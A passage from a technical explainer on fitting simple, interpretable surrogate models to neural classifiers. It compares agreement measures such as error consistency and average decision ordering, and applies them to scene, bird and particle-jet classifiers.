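after putting the features on a common scale. This is the L1 penalty. A coefficient stays at exactly zero unless moving it away from zero lowers L by more than λ per unit, so weak features drop out. Lowering λ step by step lets more of them in.

A plot of the share of matched labels on held-out images against the number of features typically rises steeply and then flattens. If the network labels 70 per cent of the cells round, a student with no features can match 70 per cent of its labels by always predicting "round", so only the rise above that level is due to the features. People usually stop adding features where the curve bends, but locating the bend is a judgement, so the whole curve is more informative than one chosen point.

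The curve also doesn't show the best possible match for each number of features, because the L1 penalty shrinks the coefficients it keeps. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, review methods that limit the number of features directly. With 112 candidates there are 2¹¹², or about 5 × 10³³, possible subsets, and no known algorithm finds the best one quickly in every case. For linear regression, though, modern solvers have found provably optimal subsets from hundreds to a few thousand candidates. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) describes the general goal as trading fidelity on a stated set of images against simplicity, which may be measured by the number of features, the depth of a tree or the number of rules.

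### From TREPAN to current students

Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced TREPAN, an algorithm that grows a decision tree by querying a network and aims to match the network's predictions closely. Each split leaves fewer examples for the branches below, but the network can label as many new ones as the tree needs. This is harder when the tree uses handcrafted features such as area, aspect ratio and brightness, because an image classifier can only label images, and many different images share the same three values.

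*Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (Frosst and Hinton, 2017) used a tree in which each node computes a weighted sum of the pixels and sends the image left or right with some probability. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a tree of depth 8 reached 94.45 per cent accuracy when it learned from the true labels and 96.76 per cent when it learned from a mixture of true labels and a network's predictions. The network reached 99.21 per cent. These figures measure accuracy, not fidelity, which is how often the tree agrees with the network. The nodes also contain learned pixel patterns that a person still has to interpret.

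The test on the Letter data set is closer to handcrafted features, since the data describe capital letters by simple numerical measurements. Distillation raised a tree's accuracy from 78.0 to 81.0 per cent, against 95.9 per cent for the teacher, a group of networks. The tree must therefore have disagreed with its teacher on at least 14.9 per cent of the letters. The networks learned from the same measurements, so the disagreement must come from the tree's form or its training, not from missing features.

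Problems in training alone can reduce agreement. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) found that student networks often make very different predictions from their teachers even when they have the capacity to match them perfectly. In one experiment, adding artificial training images made a student match a teacher of the same design more closely but also made it less accurate. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also found that agreement never reached 100 per cent. Logistic regression with an L1 penalty avoids this problem because its loss has no false minima where fitting can get stuck.

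Recent methods use different kinds of student. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives an algorithm that distils networks into decision trees in polynomial time, provided that the network's internal features linearly encode the tree's intermediate steps. CoReX, the method in *Telling More with Concepts and Relations* (2024), lets the student use relations between parts, so that "spout right of handle" can separate a teapot from a vase. Craig, Huang and Panigrahi (2026), in *Interpretable AI with local distillation*, fit a separate sparse linear student for every new case, and note that the teacher can take images as input while the student takes only named measurements. In predicting fuel economy from a table of car data, their local students had a squared error of 5.59, compared with 10.81 for a single linear model and 5.25 for the teacher. The drawback is that each car has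 a different set of coefficients.

### Why label agreement misleads

Label agreement is the share of images that the student and the network label the same way. Two classifiers that are usually right will usually agree even if they work differently, so label agreement is easy to misread.

Suppose two binary classifiers each label 95 per cent of cells correctly and make their errors independently. Both are right on 0.95² = 90.25 per cent of cells and both are wrong on 0.05² = 0.25 per cent. With only two classes, they give the same label whenever both are wrong, so their accuracy alone makes them agree on 90.5 per cent of cells.

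Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this with a measure called error consistency. Let c_obs be the share of images on which both classifiers are right or both are wrong. For independent classifiers with accuracies p₁ and p₂, the expected share is

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂),

and error consistency is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

In the example, c_obs and c_exp are both 0.905, so κ is 0. If the two classifiers always made errors on the same cells, κ would be 1.

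Error consistency is Cohen's kappa, an older measure of agreement between raters, applied to whether each answer is correct. Kappa for the labels themselves is very different. If the classes are equally common and the errors fall evenly on both, two raters guessing at random would agree half the time, so kappa for the labels is (0.905 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.81. This removes only the agreement expected from guessing, while error consistency also removes the agreement that comes from being right, much as within-class R² removes the difference between the classes.

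In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) interpret κ for two equally accurate classifiers as the share of answers that one copies from the other, assuming it answers independently the rest of the time. The table applies this interpretation to a network and a student that are both 95 per cent accurate.

| Measure | Independent errors | Student copies half of the network's answers |
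|---|---|---|
| Label agreement | 90.5% | 95.25% |
| Error consistency | 0 | 0.5 |
| Agreement on the network's errors | 5% | 52.5% |

Agreement on the network's errors is the share of the network's mistakes for which the student gives the same wrong label. It is the simplest of the three checks, and it changes far more than overall agreement.

Error consistency (κ) cannot get close to 1 when the student is much less accurate than the network, as simple students tend to be. If the network is 95 per cent accurate and the student 80 per cent, the network must be right and the student wrong on at least 15 per cent of images. The highest possible κ is then (0.85 − 0.77)/(1 − 0.77), or 0.35, even if the student reproduces all the network's mistakes. If either classifier is perfect and the other is not, κ is 0. Klein and colleagues suggest testing on a set of images that the reference classifier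 gets half right, so that κ again equals the copied share whatever the other classifier's accuracy. The laboratory would then need to collect many more of the network's errors.

κ is also noisy because errors are scarce. A network with 95 per cent accuracy makes about 15 errors on 300 photographs, so a few of them can shift κ considerably. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95 per cent confidence interval still spanned about 0.2 at 400 images, and it was wider when accuracies were close to 100 per cent. They recommend bootstrapping, or recomputing κ on many random resamples of the images to see how much it varies.

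Student and network can also have a positive κ without sharing a method, since a blurred photograph may defeat any classifier. Geirhos and colleagues found that the errors of image networks with different designs were more alike than those of two people. The laboratory can control for this by training a second student, with the same form and features, on the true labels. If this student matches the network as well as the distilled one does, distillation has picked up nothing specific to the network. Even if student and network agreed perfectly, they might use different evidence, just as two sorting algorithms can return identical lists by different steps.

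### More than two classes, and probabilities

With many classes, error consistency counts some disagreements as agreement. If the network labels a bedroom a kitchen and the student labels it a bathroom, κ rises because both are wrong. *Exploring new ways* (2023) therefore considers only images that both classifiers get wrong and divides the number of different errors by the number of identical ones. Agreement per class is also worth reporting. It is the student's recall for each class, meaning the share of images given that label by the network that the student labels the same way.

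Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also object that comparing labels ignores confidence. Two models that give a class probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 disagree on the label although they are nearly identical, while two that give it 0.99 and 0.51 agree. Their alternative, CAPA, was developed for language models. To measure observed agreement, it multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds the products. CAPA treats different wrong answers as different and corrects for accuracy, but it is a poor measure of how closely probabilities match. In the two cases above, the sums are 0.50 and 0.51, so the nearly identical pair has slightly lower observed agreement.

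The Jensen–Shannon divergence suits that purpose better. It averages the information-theoretic distance from each model's probabilities to the midpoint between them, and it is 0 when they are identical. It is about 0.0003 bits for the first pair and 0.27 bits for the second. It doesn't correct for accuracy, so it complements error consistency. Another option is to measure agreement in how two classifiers rank images, which needs no decision threshold.

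### Explaining a scene classifier with labelled attributes

*ELUDE* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) is the fullest test of distillation on an image classifier. It uses attributes rather than handcrafted features. People had marked which objects and parts appear in each photograph, and the student model's only input was a list of ones and zeros for items such as "sky" or "bed".

The teacher was ResNet18, a fairly small image network trained on Places365, a dataset of scenes in 365 categories. The student was an L1-penalized logistic regression on 112 attributes, trained to predict the teacher's hard labels. Its data came from a different dataset, ADE20k, with 11,839 photographs for training and 3,947 each for tuning and testing.

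Because the photographs were new to the network, the researchers wanted to know how well any student could do with them. They trained a linear student on the same photographs, using the network's own features from the layer just before the scores, and took its agreement with the network as the ceiling. This ceiling is a practical benchmark, not a mathematical limit like R²max, because the network's last layer is already a linear function of those features that matches every label. The shortfall from 100 per cent is the agreement lost by having to relearn that function from ADE20k.

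For the choice between indoor and outdoor scenes, the ceiling was 97.7 per cent and the attributes reached 95.7 per cent. The student used only six of them. Sky (+2.14), tree (+1.44) and building (+0.87) counted towards "outdoor", and floor (−1.59), wall (−1.32) and ceiling (−0.61) towards "indoor". The explanation is impressively short, but the task is easy, and two classifiers with independent errors would also agree on 95.7 per cent of images if each were 97.8 per cent accurate. Without a measure of error consistency or of agreement on the images the network gets wrong, the result doesn't show that the six attributes capture anything about the network beyond its ability to tell indoors from outdoors.

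The researchers next sorted the scenes into 16 groups. The ceiling fell to 78.0 per cent, and predictions from 29 of the 112 attributes matched only 46.2 per cent of the network's labels. Recall varied widely between groups.

| Scene group | Recall of the network's labels |
|---|---|
| Home or hotel | 99.0% |
| Commercial buildings, towns | 93.5% |
| Water, ice, snow | 60.6% |
| Forest, field, jungle | 40.2% |
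| Workplace | 14.2% |
| Shopping and dining | 12.4% |
| Cultural or historical | 6.5% |
| Cabins, gardens, farms | 4.7% |
| Outdoor transport | 3.2% |
| Seven other groups | 0.0% |

The seven groups with zero recall include indoor sports and leisure, mountains and deserts, and industrial sites. The average recall is only 21 per cent when every group has equal weight. The overall figure of 46.2 per cent comes mostly from a few groups that the student predicts well.

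The pattern was similar with all 365 categories and 660 attributes. The network assigned more than 25 photographs to each of 121 categories, and the student never predicted 46 of these. Only eight of the 121 had a recall above 80 per cent, including bedrooms, kitchens, bathrooms and streets, most of which contain distinctive objects.

### The unlabelled remainder

ELUDE then completes the explanation with features that have no names. Write a(x) for the attributes and z(x) for the network's internal features. The full student computes its scores as

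W a(x) + V U z(x),

where U compresses the internal features into r numbers and V turns those numbers into contributions to each group's score. The researchers fit W first and hold it fixed while fitting U and V. If they fitted everything at once, the student could ignore the attributes and simply copy the network's last layer.

For the 16 scene groups, adding four unlabelled numbers raised the match from 46.2 to over 70 per cent, and adding eight raised it to over 75, close to the ceiling. Although ResNet18 has 512 internal features, a choice among 16 groups depends only on the 15 differences between their scores, so a linear student never needs more than 15 such numbers. Eight is therefore about half the maximum. By the same reasoning, 15 numbers should be enough when the student uses internal features alone, so it is unclear why the paper puts that minimum at 32, unless the extra numbers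 made training easier.

To find out what the numbers represent, the researchers looked at the photographs with the highest and lowest values. Some directions seemed to correspond to recognisable things, such as castle-like buildings, people eating, shop windows and golf courses. Heatmaps of the image regions behind the remainder overlapped with labelled objects by 6.5 per cent on average, slightly less than the 8.8 per cent for the whole network. The difference is small, so the remainder may also carry information about the labelled attributes. The fitting doesn't prevent this, so the rise from 46 to 75 per cent can't all count as evidence of new concepts.

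Ramaswamy and colleagues warn that someone could misuse the method by citing a low-dimensional remainder as proof that a model is interpretable enough. The unlabelled features still affect the prediction, even when there are few of them.

### Birds, and a network built from attributes

The second test used CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species labelled with attributes such as bill shape and throat colour. One teacher was a concept bottleneck model built on 112 of these attributes. A student given the human labels for the same attributes matched only 29.4 per cent of the model's outputs. When the teacher was an ordinary ResNet18, the student matched 26.6 per cent.

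The first result likely arises because the bottleneck model passes on continuous values, which can carry more information than whether an attribute is present. Its designers had found that pushing these values towards 0 or 1 reduced its accuracy considerably. For each species, only about two of the ten attributes with the largest weights in the model were also among the ten with the largest weights in the student.

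Ramaswamy and colleagues infer that the ordinary network relies less on the attributes than the bottleneck model does. The 2.8-point gap between the two models is weak support, since the test set had only about 1,160 photographs and the gap is roughly 1.5 standard errors if the two results are independent. The remainder gives somewhat better support, because matching the bottleneck model more than 80 per cent of the time took eight unlabelled numbers, while matching the ordinary network that often took 32. The student had only about 17 training photographs per species, so both match rates probably understate what the attributes could predict.

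### Why the match falls as classes multiply

When the number of scene classes rose from two to 16, the match fell by 49.5 points, from 95.7 to 46.2 per cent. The ceiling, set by a student with the network's own features, fell by 19.7 points, so about two fifths of the drop has nothing to do with the choice of attributes. Some of that is inevitable, because with 16 classes there are more ways to disagree and more images near a boundary. The growth in the gap between attributes and ceiling, from 2.0 to 31.8 points, needs another explanation.

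Missing attributes are the obvious possible cause. For indoor sports and leisure, the only attribute with any weight was sky, and its weight was negative. The absence of sky cannot distinguish a sports hall from a museum. Labelling the concepts found in the remainder, adding them to the attribute list and refitting would test this directly.

Class imbalance could produce the same symptoms. ADE20k contains many homes and hotels, so a student that maximises overall agreement gains little from learning rare groups. The L1 penalty makes this worse, because it keeps a coefficient at zero unless changing it improves the fit by more than the penalty. In scikit-learn, which the researchers used, their setting for the 16 groups means that an attribute can gain a positive weight for a group only if more than 100 of that group's training images contain it. The penalty may therefore have excluded useful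 attributes that were on the list. Refitting with equal numbers of images per group, or with a weaker penalty, would show how many of the seven zeros disappear. The flattening of the overall curve is little evidence either way, because rare groups barely affect it.

The linear form is a third possible cause. A weighted sum gives a bed the same weight whatever else is in the room, and the binary attributes omit its size and position. Fitting a more flexible student to the same attributes would show how much is lost by using a linear one. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) did this for a network that grades essays. Forests of decision trees explained 81 to 95 per cent of the variance in its grades on held-out essays, and small linear combinations of features did noticeably worse. It is unknown whether a more flexible student would also do better on scenes, since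 ELUDE's students are all linear.

### Fitting labels or fitting scores

*UFO* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by the same group, compared students trained on the network's labels with students trained on all its outputs, using 16 or 32 concepts. It measured the average distance between the student's outputs and the network's. For the 365-category network with human-labelled concepts, the distance was 4.12 after training on outputs and 60.43 after training on labels, which contain no information about the scale of the network's scores.

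The choice of target also changed the explanation. For "bedroom", the three concepts with the largest weights were bed, building (which counted against the class) and pillow when the student was fitted to the classifier's outputs, but cap, buffet and saucepan when it was fitted to labels. Across six versions that varied the target and the way of encoding concepts, the lists of the ten most important concepts for a class typically shared only one or two. The student's coefficients are therefore much less trustworthy than its overall agreement with the classifier, and a list of important features from a single fit should not be treated as a description of the network.

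Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations lose fidelity as they become easier to understand, and most of their comparisons support this. An exception is the classification of scenes as indoor or outdoor, where student models fitted to labels matched the network more closely with simple yes-or-no concepts (7.13) than with continuous ones (15.08; lower is closer).

The follow-up still used ResNet18 and Places365, and nobody appears to have repeated ELUDE's test on a newer network. ELUDE's percentages come from one small scene classifier and two bird classifiers, and there is no good basis for predicting whether the match would be higher or lower for a larger network.

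## Agreement in ranking, tested on a particle-physics classifier

Label agreement depends on the threshold between the classes, which particle physicists set differently for different analyses. Faucett, Thaler and Whiteson (2021), in *Mapping Machine-Learned Physics into a Human-Readable Space*, therefore compared classifiers by how they rank images. They also used this comparison to search thousands of formulas for the few that best reproduce a network's ranking.

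### Jets and jet images

The Large Hadron Collider smashes protons together. A quark or gluon thrown out of a collision turns into a narrow spray of particles called a jet. A W boson, which is a heavy, short-lived particle, can also produce jets by decaying into two quarks. If the W boson is moving fast enough, the two sprays overlap and look like a single jet. Such a jet typically contains two clusters of energy, while a jet from one quark or gluon typically contains one.

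A jet image maps where a jet's momentum landed. Faucett and colleagues divided the area around each jet into a 32 × 32 grid, with one axis for the angle relative to the beam and the other for the angle around it. Each pixel's value is the transverse momentum (momentum at right angles to the beam) deposited there. They discarded clumps carrying less than 3 per cent of the jet's momentum. Their five million jets, half of them from W bosons, came from a simulation, so they knew every true label.

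The classifier being explained is a convolutional network that takes these images as input. The researchers compared it with a smaller network, the surrogate, whose only inputs are handcrafted features, which physicists call observables. Six of these were already well known: the jet's mass, four ratios that compare the spread of momentum over pairs and triples of pixels, and a measure of how much better two clusters describe the jet than one.

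### Two probabilities about pairs

Draw one W jet x and one ordinary jet x′ at random. The AUC of a classifier f, called AUROC in the prostate study above, is the probability that it gives the W jet the higher score:

AUC(f) = P[f(x) > f(x′)].

Average decision ordering, or ADO, compares f with a second classifier g instead of with the truth:

ADO(f, g) = P[f(x) − f(x′) and g(x) − g(x′) have the same sign].

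An AUC of ½ means random guessing, and an ADO of ½ means the two rankings have no consistent relation. Reversing a classifier's ranking is trivial, so the paper replaces any ADO below ½ with 1 − ADO.

Suppose A and B are W jets and C and D are ordinary jets. The network scores A, B, C and D at 5, 1, 2 and −4, and the surrogate scores them at 1, 4, 2 and −3.

| Pair | Network ranks the W jet higher? | Surrogate ranks the W jet higher? | Same order? |
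|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | yes (5 > 2) | no (1 < 2) | no |
| A and D | yes (5 > −4) | yes (1 > −3) | yes |
| B and C | no (1 < 2) | yes (4 > 2) | no |
| B and D | yes (1 > −4) | yes (4 > −3) | yes |

Each classifier orders three of the four pairs correctly, so both have an AUC of 0.75. They agree on only two pairs, so their ADO is 0.5.

Cubing the network's scores gives 125, 1, 8 and −64. The order is the same, so AUC and ADO don't change. R² does change, because the best linear function of the original scores explains only 88 per cent of the variance in their cubes. The two sets are equivalent for classification, since for any threshold on one there is a threshold on the other that selects the same images.

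ADO never compares A with B, because both are W jets. If two classifiers separated the classes perfectly, their ADO would be 1 even if they ranked the W jets in opposite orders. ADO therefore rises when both classifiers are accurate, as overall R² and label agreement do. Two classifiers with AUCs of 0.9531 and 0.9504 whose mistakes were independent would have an ADO of 0.908.

### A library of 7,545 formulas

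The candidate features came from the energy flow polynomials, a family of formulas that Komiske, Metodiev and Thaler (2017) introduced in *Energy flow polynomials*. One of the simplest is

Σₐ Σ_b zₐ z_b θₐb,

where zₐ is pixel a's share of the jet's transverse momentum and θₐb is the angular distance between pixels a and b. If all the momentum lies in one pixel, the sum is 0. If two pixels 0.4 apart hold half each, it is 2 × ½ × ½ × 0.4 = 0.2. Longer formulas multiply more shares and distances together. The product θₐb θ_bc θ_ca vanishes whenever two of its three pixels coincide, so a formula built on it is zero for a jet with only two directions and responds to departures from that pattern.

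Each formula has variants that raise every share to a power κ and every distance to a power β. Setting κ to 2 emphasises the most energetic pixels, while setting it to 0 ignores energy, so the simplest formula then counts the non-empty pixels. Combining 509 patterns of multiplication with five values of κ and three of β, and dropping duplicates, gave 7,545 formulas.

Physicists call a feature infrared and collinear safe if its value stays the same when a particle emits another particle of negligible energy or splits into two that travel in the same direction. The sum of squared shares, with κ = 2, is not safe, because splitting a share of 1 into two shares of ½ lowers the sum from 1 to ½. Komiske and colleagues found that the formulas with κ = 1 form a complete linear basis for safe features, so any safe feature is a weighted sum of them, though the sum may be very long.

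### The guided search

Each round of the search has four steps:

1. Train the surrogate on the current features.
2. In a random sample of pairs, find those that the network and the surrogate order differently.
3. Rank these disputed pairs with each formula in the library on its own, and pick the formula that agrees with the network most often.
4. Add it to the features and start again, until the ADO is close enough to 1 or stops rising.

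The search takes little compute because only the third step goes through the whole library, and that step involves no training. In the first step the surrogate is trained on the true labels, and the network's ranking affects only which features are chosen. A surrogate trained on the network's scores might match it more closely, so the ADOs in the paper may understate how well the chosen features could reproduce the network.

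The search could instead use the true labels and look for formulas that correct the surrogate's mistakes. But some W jets look so much like ordinary jets that even the best possible classifier would order some pairs wrongly. These pairs remain among the mistakes in every round and distort the choice of formula. Judging by the paper's figures, the network also misorders about two thirds of the pairs that the six known features misorder. If the target is the network's ranking, a good enough surrogate could match every pair. In a test that started from jet mass and momentum, the label-guided search never exceeded an AUC of 0.951 in seven rounds, while the network-guided search reached 0.9528.

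Das, Kasieczka and Shih (2022), in *Feature Selection with Distance Correlation*, repeated the comparison on top-quark jets and also found that this search worked slightly better with a network as its guide. Their own method worked equally well with either guide. It concentrates on jets that are hard for the surrogate to classify, whatever their labels, and picks the formula that most strengthens the statistical dependence between the features and the target. The advantage of using a network as the guide therefore depends partly on how the search selects difficult cases.

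The search is greedy, adding one formula at a time, so it can miss two formulas that are useful only together. It also can't construct ratios, so it would not find four of the six known features, which are ratios of energy flow polynomials, unless someone had put them in the library. Faucett and colleagues tried a more thorough search that trains a new surrogate for every candidate in every round, which was feasible only with a reduced library of 486 formulas. The thorough search matched the network's AUC with six formulas instead of seven, but the guided search had finished before the thorough one completed its first round.

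### Equal accuracy, different decisions

| Inputs | AUC | ADO with the network |
|---|---|---|
| Jet mass alone | 0.898 | 0.807 |
| Six known features | 0.9504 | 0.971 |
| Six known features and one formula from the search | 0.9528 | 0.971 |
| 488 features (jet mass, momentum and 486 formulas) | 0.9535 | 0.978 |
| Jet image (the network itself) | 0.9531 | 1 |

The AUC of 0.898 and the ADO of 0.807 for jet mass can't describe the same ranking. A ranking with an AUC of 0.898 orders 10.2 per cent of pairs wrongly and the network orders 4.7 per cent wrongly, so the two can disagree on at most 14.9 per cent, and the ADO must be at least 0.851. Three of the other known features show smaller mismatches of the same kind. The AUC probably comes from a classifier that uses the peak in mass near 80.4 GeV, the mass of the W boson, and the ADO from ranking jets by mass itself, which puts the heaviest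 ordinary jets at the top. If so, 0.807 understates how well mass can reproduce the network's ranking.

The surrogate built on the six known features almost matches the network's AUC but orders 2.9 per cent of pairs differently. The difference between the two AUCs is the share of pairs that only the network orders correctly minus the share that only the surrogate does, so the network is right on about 55 per cent of the pairs on which they differ.

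The formula that the search selected is

Σ zₐ² z_b² z_c² z_d² √(θₐb θ_bc θₐc θₐd),

summed over all choices of four pixels. It agreed with the network on 62 per cent of the disputed pairs, and adding it closed nearly all of the gap in AUC. The ADO did not move. Surrogate and network still order 2.9 per cent of pairs differently, and on those pairs each is right about half the time. The paper says that this one feature came close to "duplicating the CNN strategy", but that is true only of the network's accuracy, because the surrogate matched its decisions equally well without the new feature.

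The winning formula was also barely ahead of its competitors, with 62.07 per cent agreement against 62.05 for the number of non-empty pixels, which came third and raised the AUC to 0.9525. Faucett and colleagues suggest that the winning formula improves the classification by responding to departures from the two clusters of a W jet, while the pixel count helps to distinguish quark jets from gluon jets in the background. The best formula with κ = 1 ranked 5,531st and left the AUC at 0.9507, so the missing information was hard to express compactly with safe features.

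### Starting from mass and momentum

In a second experiment, the search started with only the jet's mass and transverse momentum, to imitate a field without a long tradition of feature design.

| Formulas added | AUC | ADO with the network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9119 | 0.915 or 0.926 |
| 1 | 0.9382 | 0.957 |
| 2 | 0.9458 | 0.967 |
| 3 | 0.9476 | 0.969 |
| 5 | 0.9504 | 0.971 |
| 7 | 0.9528 | 0.974 |

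The first row has two ADOs because the paper's text and table give different values. The first formula emphasises energetic particles at small angles, the second emphasises low-energy particles at wide angles, and the third counts non-empty pixels. No formula with κ = 1 appeared until the fourth round. The paper points out that this may be partly because the library contains four times as many unsafe formulas as safe ones.

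With five added formulas, the surrogate has the same AUC and ADO as the one built on the six known features, although the two share only one feature, jet mass. A high ADO therefore doesn't identify which features the network computes.

### Missing information or training noise

The paper attributes the remaining gap in ADO to information that the features do not capture, but some of it could be noise from training. When two jets look about equally W-like, a classifier ranks them almost arbitrarily, and reversing their order barely reduces its accuracy. The 488 features order 2.2 per cent of pairs differently from the network despite having a slightly higher AUC, so a lack of useful information probably does not explain the whole gap.

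Training the same network twice from different random starting values and computing the ADO between the copies would help settle the question. If the copies had an ADO of 0.978, the 488 features would match the network as well as a second copy does. With an ADO of 0.995, most of the disagreement would be specific to the features. The paper does not give the ADO between copies, and its cross-validation yields uncertainties only for the AUC.

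*Learning to Isolate Muons* (Collado, Bauer and colleagues, 2021) offers the nearest substitute. Muons are heavier relatives of the electron, and the task is to separate those that come from the decay of heavy bosons from those produced inside jets. The standard features, called isolation cones, add up the energy within some distance of the muon. A classifier using ten cones and the total momentum had an AUC of 0.807 and an ADO of 0.884 with the guiding network. Adding five energy flow polynomials raised the AUC to 0.857, matching the network's, but raised the ADO only to 0.900, which closed about a seventh of the gap to perfect agreement.

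Two other networks, with different designs but the same detector data, had ADOs of 0.950 and 0.951 with the guiding network, despite having lower AUCs. The features thus disagree with the guiding network on twice as many pairs as the other networks do, so roughly half of their disagreement on this task goes beyond the usual variation between networks. That fraction may not hold for W jets, where the overall disagreement is much smaller.

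### Electrons, recorded muons and an anomaly detector

The search has also worked on electrons. *Learning to Identify Electrons* (Collado, Howard and colleagues, 2020) reports an AUC of 0.945 for seven standard features and 0.972 for a convolutional network. Adding one formula, the sum of the squared shares, to the features raised their AUC to 0.970. Giving the network the seven standard features as extra inputs raised its AUC only to 0.973, so it was already extracting nearly everything those features contain. The same test on W jets would show whether the features and the network hold different information.

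All of these results come from simulations. In *Learning to Isolate Muons in Data*, Witkowski, Nachman and Whiteson (2023) used real collisions from 2012, which have no true labels. They trained networks to tell apart two mixtures of events, in which 98.9 and 56.0 per cent of the muons came from boson decay. If the mixtures differ only in their proportions, the best classifier for separating them is also the best for separating the two kinds of muon. Nine isolation cones gave an AUC of 0.848, adding one formula raised it to 0.871, and the network on the full data reached 0.874. The formula was different from those chosen in the earlier simulations, which did slightly worse on the real data (0.865 to 0.868) even though there were four or five of them. A list of features obtained from simulated images may therefore partly describe the simulation.

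In *Creating Simple, Interpretable Anomaly Detectors for New Physics in Jet Substructure*, Bradshaw, Chang and Ostdiek (2022) applied the method to a network that compresses and reconstructs images of ordinary jets and flags those it reconstructs badly. One of their two surrogates learned the network's output directly, and the other learned how the network ordered pairs of jets. With the same six formulas, both ordered about 83 per cent of pairs as the network did. This is lower than the 97 per cent for W jets, but every pair here consisted of two ordinary jets, so no difference between classes made agreement easier. The surrogates detected seven of eight kinds of unusual jet at least as well as the network did.

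### Where a few formulas fall short

The guided search failed most clearly on semi-visible jets, which some theories of dark matter predict and in which part of the energy escapes the detector. Faucett, Hsu and Whiteson (2022), in *Learning to Identify Semi-Visible Jets*, simulated six versions. In the version that was hardest for the features, a set of 15 standard features had an AUC of 0.736, against 0.776 for the network. Adding a formula from the guided search raised the features' AUC only to 0.747. Training a new surrogate for every candidate formula did no better, which suggests that no small set of formulas in the library could close the gap.

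Much of the missing information lay in the weakest particles. In one version, raising the threshold for discarding clumps from 5 to 10 per cent of the jet's momentum reduced the gap from 0.019 to zero, because the network got worse. In the hardest case, a gap of 0.021 remained even at 15 per cent, and 200 rounds of the search only halved it while producing a list of 200 formulas, which is no simplification for jets that contain 60 particles on average.

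In two versions of the same study, classifiers using only the standard features match the network's AUC to within 0.002 without the search. But their ADOs with the network are only 0.844 and 0.805, so they order about 16% and 20% of the pairs differently from the network.

Jets with more complicated structure are difficult too. *Resolving Extreme Jet Substructure* (2022) covers jets with up to eight clusters. Using 136 standard features gave an accuracy of 86.9 per cent, compared with 89.2 and 91.3 per cent for two networks. A revised set of 31 features matched the first network's accuracy and came within 2 per cent of the second's.

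For top-quark jets, how close the surrogate comes to a strong network depends on the measure. Das and colleagues combined nine formulas with three basic features and reached an AUC of 0.982, close to the 0.987 of LorentzNet, one of the strongest networks. But with the threshold set to accept 30 per cent of top jets, their surrogate also accepted about one ordinary jet in 1,250, compared with about one in 2,200 for LorentzNet. AUC averages over all pairs of top and ordinary jets, so it can hide a large difference at the threshold physicists would use.

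### Why jets are a favourable case

Jet images suit this method unusually well. Each pixel records a single physical quantity, simulations supply millions of labelled examples, and decades of theory had produced six features that came within 0.0027 of the network's AUC before the search began. The library is also close to complete, since 486 of its formulas, together with jet mass and momentum, match the network's accuracy. A shortfall with only seven formulas is therefore probably due to having so few formulas or to training, and much less to the choice of library.

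A complete set of formulas doesn't guarantee a short list, as the semi-visible jets show. Faucett and colleagues note that reproducing a convolutional network with safe formulas alone might in principle take formulas with as many factors as the image has pixels. Their short lists depended on unsafe variants, which the completeness result doesn't cover. The researchers included these variants because similar features had worked on other jets.

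No theory supplies a comparable library for ordinary photographs, with formulas whose combinations cover every property that might distinguish one kind of scene from another. A guided search may therefore stall because nobody thought to include the right property.

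## What the unexplained part contains

The residual is the classifier's score minus the surrogate's prediction, r = f − g(φ). In the cell example, the better set of features explained 10 of the 13 units of variance in the network's score, leaving a residual variance of 3. Some of that remainder may have little to do with how the network works, so it does not necessarily show how much of the network is still not understood.

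### Four sources of residual variance

The features may leave out something the network responds to, such as a cell's dark rim, or the surrogate may combine the right features in the wrong way.

Part of the score comes from chance in training. A network starts with random weights and usually processes its training images in random order, so two networks trained in the same way give slightly different scores to the same cell. Knowing more about red blood cells won't explain that difference.

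Errors in measuring the features also add to the residual, although they have nothing to do with the network. Of these four sources, only a missing feature is a reason to look for something new.

### Comparing two training runs

Suppose the laboratory trains a second network on the same images and changes only the random starting values. It fits a surrogate to that network with the same features, then computes both sets of residuals on the same test photographs. Each residual is the sum of a shared part s and a part specific to one network:

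r₁ = s + e₁ and r₂ = s + e₂.

If the specific parts are uncorrelated with s and with each other, the covariance of the two residuals equals Var(s). Suppose both residuals have a variance of 3 and their correlation is 0.6. The covariance is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, so 1.8 of each residual's variance is shared and the remaining 1.2 is specific to its network. The shared fraction is the correlation itself, 0.6, not its square. The square, 0.36, is the share of one residual's variance that the other predicts, and it is lower because both residuals contain a specific part.

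The same numbers provide a benchmark for the surrogate. If the two surrogates make identical predictions, the networks' scores have a covariance of 10 + 1.8 = 11.8 and a correlation of 11.8/13, or 0.91. The second network, a retrained copy of the first, therefore predicts 82 per cent of the variance in the first network's score. The surrogate predicts 77 per cent, which is well short of 100 but almost as good as the retrained copy.

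Shared variance is not necessarily meaningful, because both networks learned from the same photographs and may have picked up the same coincidences. Training them on photographs of different patients would move most of those coincidences into the part specific to each network. The shared part also includes errors from the surrogates. If the aspect ratio measured from a cell's mask is too high, both surrogates will predict too high a score, and both residuals will be too low.

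### Testing the formula and the measurements

To test the linear formula, the laboratory refits both surrogates with a flexible learner, such as an ensemble of decision trees, and computes the covariance of the new residuals on held-out cells. If the covariance falls from 1.8 to 1.4, the linear formula was responsible for at least 0.4 of the shared variance. The flexible fit can also reduce the specific part, because one network's quirks may depend on the measured features.

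To test the measurements, the laboratory photographs every cell again and recomputes the features, but keeps the network's scores for the original photographs. Suppose one feature accounts for nearly all of the surrogate's predictions and its two sets of values correlate at 0.95. Random error of that size multiplies the variance the feature explains by 0.95, so a perfectly measured feature would explain about 10.5 units (10/0.95) instead of 10. The laboratory can check this estimate by averaging the two measurements, which should recover about half of the missing 0.5 units.

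| Source of the residual | Test | Variance in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks of one training run | Correlate the residuals of two networks | 1.2 |
| Wrong formula | Refit with a flexible learner | 0.4 |
| Measurement error in the features | Measure the features again | 0.5 |
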